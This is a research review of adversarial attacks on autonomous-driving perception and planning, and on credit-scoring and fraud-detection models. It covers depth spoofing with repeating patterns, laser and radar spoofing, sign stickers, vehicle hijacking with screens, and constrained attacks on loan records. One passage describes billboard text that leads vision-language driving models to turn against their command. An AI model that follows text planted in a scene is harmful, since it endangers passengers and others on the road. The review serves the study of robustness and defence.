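Training on camouflaged cars restored BEVFormer-base to 0.615 in simulation, but a smaller version of the model recovered only from 0.285 to 0.479, well short of its original 0.721. Training and testing used the same camouflage, so the results do not show whether the models would resist a new one.

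### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A *stereo camera* has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from the difference between their pictures. A nearby object shifts more from one picture to the other than a distant one does. If the shift, called the *disparity*, is $d$ pixels, the distance to the object is

$$Z = \frac{f B}{d} ,$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the space between the lenses. To find $d$, the software compares a small area in the left picture with areas along the same row of the right picture. It gives each candidate shift a matching cost $C(x,d)$, which is low when the two areas look alike, and chooses the shift with the lowest cost.

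A repeating pattern spoils this method. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, if the pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

for every whole number $n$, so several distances fit the pictures about equally well. Suppose that $fB$ is 84 and an obstacle 6.7 metres away has a disparity of 12.5 pixels. If stripes on the obstacle repeat every 4.5 pixels, disparities of 8 and 17 also fit, and they correspond to distances of 10.5 and 4.9 metres.

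Ambiguity alone does not give an attacker control, because the software may still find the right match. In one *DepthVanish* test, a patch with a pattern repeated without gaps produced an estimate of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. The attack worked only when the patch had regular gaps between the repeated textures.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that simple repeating patterns can nevertheless give an attacker fine control over the estimated distance. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras are calibrated and how they sample a scene into pixels. The made-up example above shows how sampling could favour a wrong match. Software that compares only whole-pixel shifts cannot test the true disparity of 12.5. The stripes are half a pixel out of line at 12 and 13 but line up exactly at 8 and 17, so the two wrong disparities match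 better than the two closest to the true value. Whether a plain pattern works may therefore depend on how its spacing lines up with the pixels, which could explain why it failed in the *DepthVanish* test.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested the attack on two classical matching algorithms, BM and SGBM, which don't learn from data. They also tested it on three deep learning models, a model that combines stereo pictures with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. A car could brake too late if the obstacle seemed farther away, or brake for no reason if it seemed closer.

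The team also tested the attack on the road by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), an announcement from the University of Florida, the lead researcher's institution. The pattern made part of the car appear closer than it was, and half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used automated driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. The road test showed that the attack can cause needless braking, but not that it can cause a collision by making an obstacle seem farther away than it is.

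The failure of BM and SGBM shows that deep learning does not cause every such weakness. Deep stereo models have a similar weakness, probably because they must solve the same matching problem with the same ambiguous images, so replacing the network with a readable algorithm would not fix it. Fences and other evenly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Robot builders have already seen stereo cameras place a grille much closer than it was.

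The defences that Bhupathiraju's team tested did not stop the attack. The team proposes checking the similarity scores for signs that a repeating pattern has produced a false match, then either correcting the distance or changing how the model responds.

Other attacks on stereo cameras work without repeating patterns. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes one that uses two bright lights, each of which looks brighter to one lens than to the other. The software mistakes the two lights for a single object and reports an obstacle nearby. Changing the distance between the lights changes the false obstacle's apparent distance. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the learned model instead, which optimises a camouflage for a whole object so that deep stereo models blend the object into the background.

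### Lasers, flashes and radio waves

LiDAR times the echo of each laser pulse. If the echo returns after a time $t$, the distance to the object is $ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. An attacker who fires a laser into the sensor at the right moment can create a false echo. To place a false point within a metre of the intended distance, the attacker has to time the pulse to within about 7 billionths of a second. Enough false points can look like a car or a pedestrian. A very strong beam can blind the sensor. Electromagnetic interference can also add false points or disable the sensor.

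Attackers can deceive radar in a similar way, using radio signals to create phantom obstacles, hide real vehicles or change their apparent speed. Khan and colleagues found that studies of LiDAR and radar mostly assume white-box access, whereas black-box attacks are largely limited to cameras. The laser equipment and the precise timing also make these attacks harder to carry out than putting a sticker on a sign.

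Attackers can use light to mislead an ordinary camera by projecting a false image onto a sign or shining a laser into the lens. They can also exploit the *rolling shutter* in many cameras, which records a picture one row at a time, so a rapidly flickering light brightens some rows and leaves others dark. In *Rolling in the Deep*, Guo and Tan used this effect to disrupt the distance estimates from a drone's stereo camera by adding patterns to its pictures that people do not notice.

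Laser attacks on cameras face physical obstacles that a digital test can miss. Infrared light would be invisible to drivers, but car cameras have filters that block most of it, so the attacker needs a much more powerful laser. Too much power saturates the picture, and the glare may make a detector less confident in the false object. Humidity, dust and sunlight weaken or blur the projected pattern over distance.

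### What combining sensors prevents

Most automated vehicles combine cameras with LiDAR, radar or both, which engineers call *sensor fusion*. In *early fusion*, the system merges the sensors' data first and then looks for objects in the result. In *late fusion*, it finds objects separately in each sensor's data and then compares them. A typical late-fusion rule accepts a match between a LiDAR detection $b_L$ and a camera detection $b_C$ if

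$$\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{Proj}(b_L),\, b_C\big) > \tau .$$

Here $\mathrm{Proj}$ projects the LiDAR detection onto the camera image, and $\mathrm{IoU}$ is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. The threshold $\tau$ sets how closely the boxes have to match.

Requiring the camera and LiDAR to agree on an obstacle stops the simplest attacks. The system can reject a false LiDAR echo on an empty road because the camera shows nothing there. But this requirement also makes a real obstacle easier to hide, since an attacker only has to make one of the sensors miss it. If the system instead accepts a detection from either sensor alone, hiding an obstacle is harder, but faking one is easier.

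The rule also compares positions only in the camera picture, which shows an object's direction much better than its distance. If the camera sees a real car ahead, an attacker can satisfy the rule by placing false LiDAR points closer along the same line of sight, because both boxes still overlap in the picture. Khan and colleagues describe a 2022 attack that keeps camera and LiDAR data consistent in this way. They also cite an attack on fusion models through the camera alone, and one that uses specially made objects to mislead cameras, LiDAR and radar at once.

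Few researchers have studied attacks on sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues found only seven papers, and several of those interfered with just one sensor. Sixteen of the 48 studies in their review proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they had demonstrated. Fusion probably makes many single-sensor attacks harder, but these studies give little idea of how much harder.

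Khan and colleagues ran their own simulation to show that an attacker could fool a camera and LiDAR together. They pasted a pedestrian into a recorded street picture and added a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. They built no laser equipment and assumed that an attacker could produce both signals perfectly. A more serious problem is that they call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but their own review elsewhere describes it as using only LiDAR data. If it does use only LiDAR data, the false points alone produced the phantom pedestrian, and the experiment did not test fusion.

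## Does deceiving one component make the whole vehicle fail?

Deceiving one component often leaves the vehicle's behaviour unchanged, but some attacks stop or redirect the whole vehicle, at least in simulation. The best evidence from real cars concerns traffic-sign recognition, where published attacks worked far less often than their original results suggested.

### Thirty attacks on commercial cars

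Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024) tested whether stickers could hide signs from four recent car models, all from best-selling US brands. They chose the three published methods that had already worked in the physical world against sign-recognition models they weren't designed on, and rebuilt them because none of the code was public. They designed each sticker on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the results.

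Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs (one car did both). These five pairings of car and sign, with three methods and two surrogates, made 30 combinations. The team drove past the sign three times for each combination and counted a run as a successful attack if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

Two of the 30 combinations worked in every run, and the other 28 never had any effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two rates are not quite comparable, because earlier studies generally counted the camera frames in which a research model missed the sign, whereas Wang's team counted whole drives past it.

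Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the attacked speed limit signs. One of them used a method from Eykholt's group that had transferred between research models only 18.9% of the time, so this car was easier to fool than the research models. Another method, called FTE, had transferred 89.8% of the time and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its designers' own test, but it fooled none of these four cars. Success on research models therefore did not reliably predict whether an attack would fool a car. Wang and colleagues do not know why the cars differ, but they suggest that some manufacturers may tune their systems to avoid false alarms or still use older models.

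The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four brands. The team also ran all its tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues propose that many of the attacks failed because cars store the signs they detect. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they passed the sign's position, however long that took. The team calls this *spatial memorisation*.

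To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To fake a sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose an attack works with probability 0.9 at each of 20 independent moments. The chances of hiding a sign and of faking one are

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - 0.1^{20} \approx 1 .$$

The same component-level success rate therefore gives the attacker a 12% chance of hiding a sign and near certainty of faking one.

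Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for "appearing" attacks, which create a false sign. They divide the approach into $n$ distance ranges and measure the attack's success rate $f_i$ in each. If the car can detect the sign from a distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store a sign, it has $m = d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The measures are

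$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{m/n} .$$

With equal success rates in every range, these become $f^m$ and $1-(1-f)^m$, the same formulas as in the example but with a different number of chances. The team considers two to five chances realistic, because a sign is visible for at least two to five seconds at normal speeds and the cars stored it within one second. An attack that works 90% of the time would then hide a sign in 59% to 81% of drives and fake one in at least 99%. The gap is wider for a less reliable attack. With a 50% success rate and five chances, hiding works 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%.

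The cars may need much less than a second to store a sign, so the team's main calculations average over storage times from 0.05 seconds to one second. At 25 mph, a car with the shortest storage time gets about 54 chances over 30 metres. At 30 mph, a car with a storage time of about 0.11 seconds gets 20 chances over the same distance.

The table compares the three methods on stop signs when the attacker has full access to the detector, and adds the results from the commercial cars.

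| Method | Average success at hiding the sign, full access | The same after allowing for memory (SysHA) | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt's group) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 0 of 10 |

FTE's average success rate can mislead, because the attack hid the sign 88.9% of the time within five metres but only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. A single detection at that longer range would be enough for the car to store the sign.

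The formulas assume that success at one moment is independent of success at the next, but consecutive camera frames look similar. If an attack either worked throughout an approach or failed throughout it, a 90% success rate would mean hiding the sign on 90% of drives, with or without memory. The tests on real cars suggest some dependence of this kind, since every combination worked in all three runs or in none. SysHA may therefore understate how often hiding succeeds.

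The slow test speed may also have made some attacks fail that would have worked on a road. The team drove at 5 mph on the car park roof for safety, and a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at that speed but just over two seconds at 30 mph. By the team's formula, if a car needs one second to store a sign, an attack with a 90% success rate would hide the sign in 24% of drives at 5 mph and in 79% at 30 mph. However, higher speeds also bring difficulties for the attacker, such as motion blur.

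Memory cannot explain all the results either. The car that the attacks fooled stored signs. The one car that did not store them resisted all six attacks on it, probably because the attacks failed to transfer to its recognition model.

Other tests give some support to the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. On a frame-by-frame count with full access, the hiding version succeeded about three times as often. After allowing for memory, the hiding version succeeded 45.1% of the time and the appearing version 87.6%. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports drives past fake signs in cars from leading brands. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs. This attack used a different design method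 from those that Wang's team tested, so memory may not account for the whole difference.

### How selection raises the success rate

An earlier test on a production car had a much higher success rate, largely because the researchers discarded most of their signs beforehand. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed limit signs so that a recognition system would read a different limit. They trained their own sign classifiers as surrogates and limited the changes to shades of grey, which can look like wear or sun damage.

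Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so the team first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen. They photographed the screen from different angles and distances and ran the photos through a second classifier that they had not used to design the signs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it read the original sign correctly. The team then picked a smaller set by hand and printed it. They drove the car around a test track at 30 to 70 km/h and read the sign-recognition output from the car's internal data network.

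About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. Some made the system report the false limit Morgulis and colleagues had chosen. Others made it freeze for about a minute, which the team also counted as a success. They could not find out why it froze, but the reaction shows that an altered sign can cause faults other than a wrong label.

The 40% is a share of signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, so it does not measure how often a newly designed sign would work. It may still be the more relevant figure for a patient attacker, who could rent a car of the target model, try many signs and put up only those that work. Wang's 6.67% is closer to what an attacker could expect from published methods without such preparation. But both teams measured the recognition system's output, and neither showed that a car changed its speed.

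### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers use two kinds of test to find out whether a wrong output changes how a car drives. In an *open-loop* test, the model receives sensor data but its output does not control the vehicle. In a *closed-loop* test, the output controls the vehicle, so each action changes what the sensors record next. The model might correct a small steering error in the next frame, or the error might point the camera away from the road and lead to a larger one.

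*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran three path-predicting models live on a full-size Audi Q8. The models were not connected to the controls, so the test was open-loop. They received 97 numbers describing the car's motion, the lane and up to ten nearby road users. Without an attack, the predicted end point was within about 9 centimetres of the correct one. Projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.05 moved the predicted end point by up to about 8 metres.

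This is a large error in one component, but it does not show that the Audi would have left its lane. The attacker would also need to change numbers inside the car's software. The team applied the same limit of 0.05 to all of these numbers without rescaling them, so it allows a bigger change for some than for others. If lane curvature is measured in 1/metres, a change of 0.05 would make a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 metres.

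### When other software overrules the model

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) ran closed-loop tests on complete driving programs, or *agents*, in the CARLA simulator. The three open-source agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, came from the CARLA Leaderboard, an annual driving competition. The researchers used white-box access to each agent's model to design road-surface patches meant to make the car stop or steer wrongly.

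The stopping patches worked on all three agents. They had to be corrected for the way the simulator's lighting and camera changed their colours. On TCP, an uncorrected patch failed, as did one made of random noise. The stopped car could not finish its route. Once the car stops, the patch also stays in its camera's view, which may help explain why the effect lasted.

The steering patches failed at first, although they did deceive the model. On a straight road, TCP's model predicted a path to the left, but the agent did not turn left. Two kinds of ordinary software stood between the prediction and the wheels. The first was a GPS rule. If the predicted path points too far from the next point on the planned route, TCP and NEAT ignore it and steer towards that point. The second was a *PID controller*, a standard formula for turning a planned path into steering:

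$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt} .$$

Here $u$ is the steering command and $e$ is the difference between the planned and current direction. The three constants $K$ set how strongly the car reacts to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Depending on these constants, the controller can weaken the effect of a brief wrong prediction.

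Wong and colleagues then switched off the GPS rule. The patch now made TCP leave its lane, which is strong causal evidence that the rule had protected it. NEAT still followed the road, probably because of its PID controller. The team also tested the equivalent of a perfect attack on the model by replacing its prediction with a constant left turn. With the GPS rules active, neither car left its lane. The rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

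The GPS rule compares directions, so it doesn't protect against an unnecessary stop. A rule that overrode the model's braking command would be dangerous, because the model might have detected a pedestrian, so false stops are probably harder to prevent than false turns.

### Driving with corrupted camera images

Agents with several types of sensor can also fail when only the cameras are attacked. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two CARLA agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine cameras with LiDAR. They simulated three attacks that need no access to the agent: blur, which sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser; coloured strips from electromagnetic interference; and small digital changes that create ghost objects.

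They measured the result with CARLA's driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, a collision with another vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian and two vehicles therefore scores

$$100 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 18 .$$

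When every frame was blurred, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13. It completed 65% of the route, with 11 collisions and three red-light offences. Interfuser's score fell from 74.24 to 1.47. When one frame in eleven was blurred, about twice a second, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser scored 70.

In the worst results, working LiDAR did not make up for badly blurred camera images. These results are weaker evidence about adversarial examples, because the heavy blur was visible to people and did not depend on finding a special pattern. The team also blurred the images in software instead of aiming sound at a moving car's cameras.

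Results for the other two attacks varied erratically. Under the strongest simulated interference, Transfuser scored a perfect 100 when the attack hit every fourth frame but 21.6 when it hit only every eleventh. Interfuser scored 100 under three versions of the interference attack but 74.24 with no attack, when it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. All the scores come from one route of 1,130 metres, and small differences in timing can change which vehicles the car meets. Such chance variation could explain many of the smaller differences in score, but the collapse under continuous blur is too large for that.

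Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the actions the car can take. The unattacked run shows the downside of that caution. The two agents differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the controller's effect. Switching the controller off, as Wong's team did with the GPS rule, would have been a better test.

The same team built a detector, AD², that checks for disagreement between three overlapping camera views and between consecutive frames. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. However, it had trained on the same three attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it. A method trained only on ordinary images distinguished the blur from normal driving fairly well but could not distinguish the other two attacks, so AD² might miss a new kind of attack. The team also did not connect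 AD² to the driving agents, so the perfect score covers only the detector and does not show that a warning would prevent a crash.

### Steering a car to a chosen place

An attacker who can watch the victim and adjust the attack has an advantage that a sticker does not offer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, simulated an attacker who drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the vehicle. The screen shows one of five patterns, each designed to make the victim steer in a particular direction, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. A rear camera tracks the victim, and the system calculates the correction needed to bring it back to the attacker's route:

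$$\Delta\phi = -k_l\, l_v - k_\theta\, \Delta\theta .$$

Here $l_v$ is the victim's sideways distance from that route, $\Delta\theta$ is its heading error, and the two constants set the strength of the correction. The screen then shows the pattern closest to $\Delta\phi$. The victim's own PID controller uses the same kind of feedback control.

The team tested two agents on 39 routes each, with one to three junctions where the attacker wanted a different turn from the planned one. Both agents ended up within six metres of the attacker's destination on 34 routes. Some failures occurred because the simulator itself crashed, and others because traffic lights separated the vehicles or the roads were narrow. In a separate test of 14 weather and lighting conditions on one route, the attack failed in three because of heavy rain or glare on the screen.

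The whole attack was more reliable than its individual patterns, so in this case the component result understates the danger to the whole system. After a change of pattern, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time for one agent and 78% for the other. If five changes in a row had to work, a 73% success rate would give the attack only a 21% chance. The attacker reached the destination on 87% of routes because the next pattern could correct an earlier failure.

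One of the two agents was TCP, which had resisted Wong's steering patches. If the GPS rule was not active in Sun's set-up, that would explain the difference, but the experiments also used different simulator versions and patch types. It is unclear whether the rule would stop the moving-screen attack until someone runs the attack with the rule on and off.

The hijacked cars stopped at every red light but failed to stop fully at two of five stop signs. A score that counts only collisions and traffic offences would miss most of the harm, since a passenger can arrive safely at the wrong place. Sun's physical test was much more limited, using a small indoor model car programmed to drive straight ahead and a phone as the screen. The patterns turned the car's wheels as intended, but the test did not include junctions or traffic.

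### How closely simulated agents resemble real cars

Wong and colleagues know of no deployed system that uses the agents they attacked. Carmakers keep their software secret, so outsiders can't check how similar it is to those agents. Many of the simulated attacks also assume more knowledge than an outsider would normally have. Wong's team had the model's parameters, and Sun's main tests assumed access to the target model's parameters or to a similar model. Sun's patterns also worked on two other versions of TCP, but versions of TCP are much more alike than the models of two competing carmakers.

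The simulated agents also drive too badly for commercial use. In Sun and colleagues' tests, one agent braked hard an average of 97 times per drive without an attack, and 44 times while following the attacker's vehicle. An agent this unsteady may be easier to disturb than a commercial one, but a commercial car may lack the GPS rule that protected TCP. Closed-loop simulation is better evidence of whether and how an attack spreads through a vehicle than of how often it would work on the road.

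### Models that read and reason

Some newer driving systems replace much of the chain from recognition to steering with one large model. *Vision-language models* take pictures and text as input, and *vision-language-action models* also output a path or a driving command. Using a single model leaves fewer stages at which other software could catch an error, unless engineers add checks after it. SimLingo, the other agent that Sun's team hijacked, is a vision-language-action model, and its ability to describe a scene in words did not protect it.

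These models can also mistake text in a scene for an instruction. In one example from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model was given the command "Drive ahead" but chose to turn right when it saw a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT" with an arrow. A human driver would recognise the billboard as an advertisement. In another scene, the model ignored a genuine "Road Closed" sign and drove on. In both cases, it failed to judge which text applied to it.

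This kind of attack needs no gradient, surrogate model or special pattern, only written words. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which misleading text, matched to the style of its surroundings, still worked after it was printed and photographed. However, the billboard and road-closure scenes were edited street photographs, and no vehicle moved. A check like TCP's GPS rule might have rejected the right turn because the planned route went straight ahead.

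Attackers can also manipulate a driving model through its text inputs. *ReasonBreak* (2026) does this without altering the camera images, and separates two kinds of result. In open-loop tests, the attacker tries many changes and keeps the most effective one, which gives an upper bound on how far the model can be manipulated. In closed-loop tests, the model receives one random change at each step, which shows the effect on driving without such a search. Treating the open-loop result as a crash rate would overstate the risk.

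Findings about one model may not hold for another. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) notes that surveys have identified more than 20 designs for vision-language driving systems, which use different sensors and combine images with text in different ways.

### When component results predict system failure

A component's failure rate predicts what the vehicle will do only if one also knows how many wrong outputs the vehicle needs before it acts on them. Suppose it needs at least $k$ out of $m$, and the attack succeeds each time with independent probability $p$. The chance of a system-level failure is then

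$$\sum_{j=k}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{m-j} .$$

Faking a stored sign is the case $k=1$, and hiding one is the case $k=m$. Many designs could fall in between. If a car acted on whatever it saw in at least 10 of 20 frames, an attack with a 30% success rate per frame would work about 5% of the time, while one with a 90% success rate would almost always work. A moderate difference in success rate against the component can therefore decide whether the vehicle fails.

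The same arithmetic applies to the camouflaged Audi that detectors missed in about half of the samples. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in 20 consecutive frames would be about one in a million. But if they all occurred at the same few angles, a car approaching from one of those angles might miss it every time. Test reports would be more useful if they showed where along an approach the failures occur, as well as the average failure rate.

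Even a component that fails in every frame will not affect the vehicle if other software overrules it, as with TCP's steering. Deceiving a component is most likely to make the vehicle fail when a single error is enough to cause the failure and nothing independent checks for that error, which is why false signs and false stops worked so well. Component results predict vehicle failure least reliably when the attacker can watch the vehicle and try again, because even a weak attack on the component can then succeed against the whole car.

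## How robust are credit-scoring and fraud-detection models?

Credit-scoring and fraud-detection models can fail badly under attack, but how badly depends on what the attacker can change and know in each study. In one test on real loan records, a neural network under attack missed essentially all the bad loans it had caught before. In another, attackers who could change only a few fields cut the share of bad loans a model caught from 76% to 65%. All the results below come from component-level tests, in which no lender paid out any money.

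### Rules that an altered record has to obey

Unlike an altered photograph, an altered loan record has to obey rules to be valid. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort these rules into four types:

- **Fixed fields.** A credit bureau reports an applicant's past bankruptcies, so the applicant cannot edit them.
- **Limits.** The number of open accounts cannot fall below zero.
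- **Types.** The number of accounts must be whole, and a loan's purpose must come from a list. A gradient might point towards 0.3 of a car loan, which does not exist.
- **Relationships.** Some fields have to agree with others.

Relationships cause particular trouble for attacks borrowed from image research. Suppose someone borrows an amount $A$ for $n$ months at a monthly interest rate $r$ and repays it in equal instalments. Each instalment must be

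$$I = \frac{A\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}} .$$

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 12% a year has a monthly rate $r$ of 0.01 and an instalment of $332.14. If an attacker lowers the amount to $9,000 and leaves the instalment alone, a simple check would reject the record as inconsistent, because paying $332.14 a month on $9,000 implies a rate of about 19.5%, not 12%. To keep the rate and term unchanged, the attacker must also lower the instalment to $298.93.

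### How Constrained Adaptive Attack obeys the rules

Constrained Adaptive Attack, or CAA, begins with a version of projected gradient descent that subtracts a penalty for every broken rule. It tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \ell\big(h(x), y\big) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss of the model $h$ and each $\omega_i$ is a rule. The penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule, and otherwise measures how far the record is from obeying it. For the $9,000 loan with the old instalment, the gap is $33.21.

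An earlier attack from Simonetto's group relied on penalties alone and had no measurable effect on five credit models. CAA therefore repairs the record after every step by recalculating any field that a rule determines from others. In the loan example, it could change the amount and then set the instalment to match. CAA also halves its step size when progress stalls, and it searches from both the original record and a random point nearby. The repairs made the gradient search more effective against one network, TabNet, reducing the share of bad loans it caught from 30.4% to 6.3%.

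If the gradient search fails on a record, CAA tries a genetic search, which needs no gradient. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and retains those that best fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules. Which search works better depends on the model. The TabTransformer network still caught 27.1% of bad loans under the gradient search, but only 10.7% under the genetic search. Another network, VIME, caught 2.6% under the gradient search and 24.1% under the genetic search.

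### Results on Lending Club loans

Simonetto's group tested CAA on about 1.2 million loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. The models predicted which borrowers would fail to repay. The team treated 19 fields that the lender controls as fixed and wrote ten rules for how fields must relate to each other. They attacked only bad loans that a model had correctly flagged, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, and counted any altered record that broke a rule as a failed attack. Robust accuracy here therefore means the share of bad loans that the model still flags under attack.

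*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 models across five tasks. The table gives its credit results for five network designs, with and without adversarial training.

| Network | Bad loans caught, ordinary training | The same under attack | Bad loans caught, adversarial training | The same under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
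| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After ordinary training, the five networks perform almost equally well on ordinary records but differ under attack. Performance on ordinary records is therefore a poor predictor of robustness, and the correlation between the two was only 0.15 across the ordinarily trained credit models in the benchmark. STG stands out as more robust, perhaps because it learns to ignore some fields, leaving an attacker fewer to exploit, but the benchmark does not test this explanation.

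Adversarial training almost completely protected TabTransformer and RLN from attack but did little for VIME. It made STG and TabNet miss most or all bad loans even without an attack. Simonetto and colleagues also combined adversarial training with artificial extra records. One of the simplest methods, which makes a new record by taking half the fields from each of two real records in the same class, often worked best, but no method was best on every task.

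The figures measured under attack are upper bounds on robustness. When the team raised the budget from 1 to 5, the share of bad loans that STG caught under attack rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so the search must have missed some attacks that work. Even at a budget of 0.25, the weakest networks caught almost no bad loans under attack, with TabNet catching 0.7% and RLN none.

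Among ordinarily trained models, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between resistance to attacks that ignored the rules and resistance to attacks that obeyed them. A lender therefore could not use a simpler test that ignores the rules to learn how well such a model resists attacks that obey them.

However, CAA's gradient search requires the model's parameters, and the attacker must also know every field the model uses. Simonetto and colleagues point out that lenders often calculate extra fields that applicants never see. An applicant who changes one answer may unknowingly change several of these fields or make them contradict each other. The data also covers only loans that Lending Club approved.

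### Hiding fraudulent card payments

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attacked a logistic regression model trained on card payments. The data covered 284,807 transactions by European cardholders over two days in 2013. Only 492 were fraudulent, so a model that approved everything would be right 99.8% of the time. Recall, the share of frauds that a model catches, is therefore a more useful measure than accuracy. An attack using the fast gradient sign method cut recall from 0.92 to 0.56, while accuracy stayed at 0.99.

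A fraudster could not carry out this attack as described. To protect customers, the publishers of the data replaced all the original fields except time and amount with 28 *principal components*, each a weighted mixture of the original fields. The attack shifted every component by 2.2. In one example, the last component went from −0.15 to −2.35, while the amount fell only from 19.73 to 17.53. A fraudster can choose a shop, an amount and a time, but cannot set a component directly, and changing one real field would normally move many components together. Since the original fields are secret, outsiders cannot check whether any real purchase would produce the shifted values.

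Recall fell to 0.56 at a budget of 2.2 and stayed there for larger budgets. This is puzzling because the attack's effect on a logistic regression grows in proportion to the budget, so a large enough budget should hide every fraud. Fok and colleagues suggest that very large changes may move a record to where they no longer affect its classification, but that cannot happen in a linear model. Rounding could be the cause. If a fraud's predicted probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and the attack changes nothing. In that case, a better version of the same attack would have pushed recall well below 0.56.

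The altered payments also fooled a different kind of model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It missed 34 of the 36 frauds that had got past the logistic regression, a transfer rate of 94%, but with only 36 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 99%. The two models had learned from the same dataset, whereas a fraudster would have to build a surrogate without the bank's transaction records, and it would probably resemble the bank's model less closely.

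### False statements by loan applicants

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested a logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer, the design behind most language models, on about 396,000 Lending Club loans between private individuals. They let the attacker change only fields that an applicant could plausibly falsify: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, the share of that credit in use, the loan's purpose and the postcode.

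They measured performance mainly by *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan as safer than a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In a preliminary test where the attacker could change any field, projected gradient descent reduced the AUC to 0.74. When the attacker could change only the fields listed above, the three models' AUCs fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.87.

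A small fall in AUC can hide a larger fall in the share of bad loans a model catches at the lender's cutoff. DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the smallest change that will alter a model's classification, lowered the transformer's AUC only from 0.905 to 0.856, but it cut the share of bad loans the transformer caught from 76% to 51%. That share fell from 76% to 56% for the logistic regression and from 77% to 75% for the ordinary neural network.

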